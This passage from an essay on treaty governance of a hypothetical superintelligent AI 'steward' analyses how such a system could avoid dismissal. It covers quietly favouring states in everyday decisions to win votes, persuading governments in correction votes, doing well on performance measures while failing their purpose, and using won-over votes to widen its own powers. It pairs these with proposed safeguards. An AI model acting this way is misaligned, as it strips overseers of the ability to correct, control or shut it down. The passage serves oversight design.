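A formula with up-to-date weights can still fail if the steward influences how states vote. The best evidence that governments pay for influence in international bodies comes from the UN Security Council. Ten of its 15 members serve two-year terms and cannot be re-elected immediately, so researchers can compare the same country before, during and after its term.

In 2006, the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker used more than fifty years of aid data to measure how a temporary seat on the UN Security Council affects a developing country's aid. Aid from the United States rose by 59% while a country held a seat, and aid from the UN rose by 8%. The increase began around the time of the country's election and disappeared almost as soon as its term ended. The extra US aid averaged about $16 million a year, and about $45 million in years when the Council was dealing with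 a major crisis.

Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found similar patterns at the IMF and the World Bank. In data for 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, temporary members of the UN Security Council were more likely to have an IMF loan programme. A later study of 314 IMF loans found that Council members' loans came with about 30% fewer conditions. At the World Bank, temporary members received more projects but not larger loans.

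These studies show that governments receive more money when they hold a seat, but not that the money changed their votes. Some of it may have rewarded governments for voting as they would have done anyway. A government can also lose money by voting against a donor's wishes. In 1990, Yemen voted against authorising force against Iraq. An American diplomat reportedly called it the most expensive "no" Yemen would ever cast, and the United States cut its aid to Yemen.

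The number of governments a steward would have to win over depends on the formula. To stay in office, it needs enough votes to block a dismissal, and to get new instructions that widen its powers, it needs enough to pass a motion. The table gives the smallest number of members that could supply the votes in each case, using 2026 populations and current IMF quotas.

| Formula | Members needed to block | Members needed to pass |
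|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, two-thirds | 65 | 129 |
| Population, two-thirds | 2 | about 17 |
| Square root, 55.5% | about 30 | about 43 |
| IMF votes, two-thirds | 4 | about 19 |
| IMF votes, 85% | 1 | nearly 50 |
| Double majority with the EU's percentages | 4 | 107 |

The smallest blocking group is not always the cheapest to buy. Under the population formula, India and China alone can block a correction, but both governments have large resources and would be hard to buy. Under equal votes, blocking takes 65 members, all of which could be very small states. At the average price in Kuziemko and Werker's data, buying all 65 would cost about $1 billion a year. This estimate is crude because it is based on what one government spent on seats in a much smaller body, but a steward that ran much of the world economy could afford many times as much. A blocking group looks harder to buy under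 the square-root rule. A steward that avoided the large states would have to win over about 150 of the smallest, which together have about a sixth of the world's people.

A steward would rarely need to bribe a government for its vote, because it could favor that government's country in everyday decisions, such as where to build a power station or which port to repair first. A small bias in those decisions would be hard to prove. The treaty could require the steward to allocate benefits by published rules that leave it little discretion. Auditors could also use the economists' method to test whether a state's benefits rise when its vote becomes important, for instance after it joins a rotating committee or when a vote is expected to be close. Secret ballots would make it harder to reward a particular vote, but they would also hide a government's vote from its own citizens. They suit votes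 to pause the steward, where retaliation is the main worry, better than votes to approve new instructions, for which governments should have to answer at home.

### Persuading voters

Persuasion is harder to police than payment, because a steward accused of malfunctioning ought to be able to defend itself. Experiments already show that AI systems far weaker than a steward have measurable persuasive effects. In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated social and political questions with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic information about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time in pairs where one side did better.

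Larger experiments followed. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive 19 models were with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across more than 700 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In Canada and Poland, the conversations moved opposing voters by about 10 points on a 100-point scale.

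People do not resist persuasion much better when a mistake costs them money. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to influence them. An AI model steering them towards wrong answers lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points, more than human persuaders did, even though the human persuaders also had money at stake.

The participants in these experiments were members of the public in short conversations, whereas a foreign ministry has experts and time to check claims. But a steward would deal with governments for years and would hold most of the evidence. The models tested are also well behind today's, so the results are better read as a minimum than as a forecast.

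Modest persuasion can decide a vote that requires a supermajority. Suppose 193 states each have a 70% chance of voting to dismiss the steward, independently of one another. A two-thirds majority then succeeds about 85% of the time. If the steward's arguments lower each state's chance to 60%, dismissal succeeds about 3% of the time, though it would still be almost certain under a simple majority. Since one steward would talk to every government, its influence would probably be similar across many states, and adding voters would not average it out.

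It would help if the treaty required the steward to make its case publicly and in writing once a motion is pending, so that other governments and rival AI systems could check it. The treaty could also ban the steward from contacting delegations privately about the vote. It would be worrying if several governments changed position in the same week and gave the same reasons, without any new evidence from the inspectors.

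### When the checks fail together

These remedies depend on people who can recognise a biased decision or a misleading argument. Rost argues that a large enough gap in intelligence takes this ability away. Theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, which Rost calls cognitive comparability. Nobody had to state this assumption while every ruler was human.

Central banks show how oversight works when the gap in ability between overseer and overseen is moderate. A legislature can demand to see the bank's reasoning, question its governor and replace its leaders. These checks are fairly independent. A bank that publishes little about its reasoning may still have to answer hard questions, and a legislature that cannot follow the economics can still see whether inflation is on target. With a superintelligent steward, all three checks weaken together if people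 cannot understand and judge what it does. Publishing the reasoning helps only if someone can follow it, questioning helps only if someone can judge the answers, and replacement helps only if the steward cannot evade dismissal and someone can tell that it has failed.

Adding safeguards helps less when they can all fail for the same reason. If an inspectorate, a court and a vote of states each had an independent 10% chance of missing a serious fault, all three would miss it about one time in a thousand. If all three relied on the same ability to understand the steward, and that ability failed 10% of the time, they would all miss the fault at least one time in ten, so together they would work more like one safeguard than three.

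Rost takes seriously the idea that states can judge a steward by its results without understanding its reasoning, as patients judge a doctor, but sees two difficulties. When a steward runs much of the world, nobody can reliably tell what would have happened without it. The steward would also understand the performance measures better than the people using them, and could do well on the measures while failing at what they were meant to track. This objection is convincing for slow or hidden harm, such as a gradual loss of political freedom, but much weaker for gross failures. A government does not need to understand the steward to know that its hospitals have lost power, and a correction vote is probably most dependable in such cases.

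Rost argues conceptually and does not measure how large the gap must be before the checks fail together. Rost also allows for remedies. If the steward's reasoning is hard to follow only because people lack the right tools, better research on how AI systems work could let the overseers judge it again. Several AI systems with different goals could also check one another, though a single steward would then no longer be in charge. These remedies change the steward or its overseers, not the votes.

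Votes also cannot preserve a government's ability to manage without the steward. Rost describes legislatures handing over one task at a time because the steward does each one better. Every step may be lawful and popular, and a crisis can speed up the process. After enough steps, states may still have the votes to dismiss the steward but no officials who know how to do its work, so they would vote to keep it even if they no longer trusted it. Lowering the pass mark would not help. A treaty could require states to keep staff and working systems for essential services, and to practise running those services during short scheduled pauses of the steward.

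Rost suggests limiting an AI's authority to areas where people can judge the outcomes for themselves. Checking whether a state has dismantled its missiles might qualify, because human inspectors can count missiles, but deciding how the world economy should develop over fifty years would not. The steward's mandate should include such a limit from the start, and removing it should take a larger majority than pausing the steward does. Otherwise, a steward that had won over enough governments could use their votes to widen its own powers.
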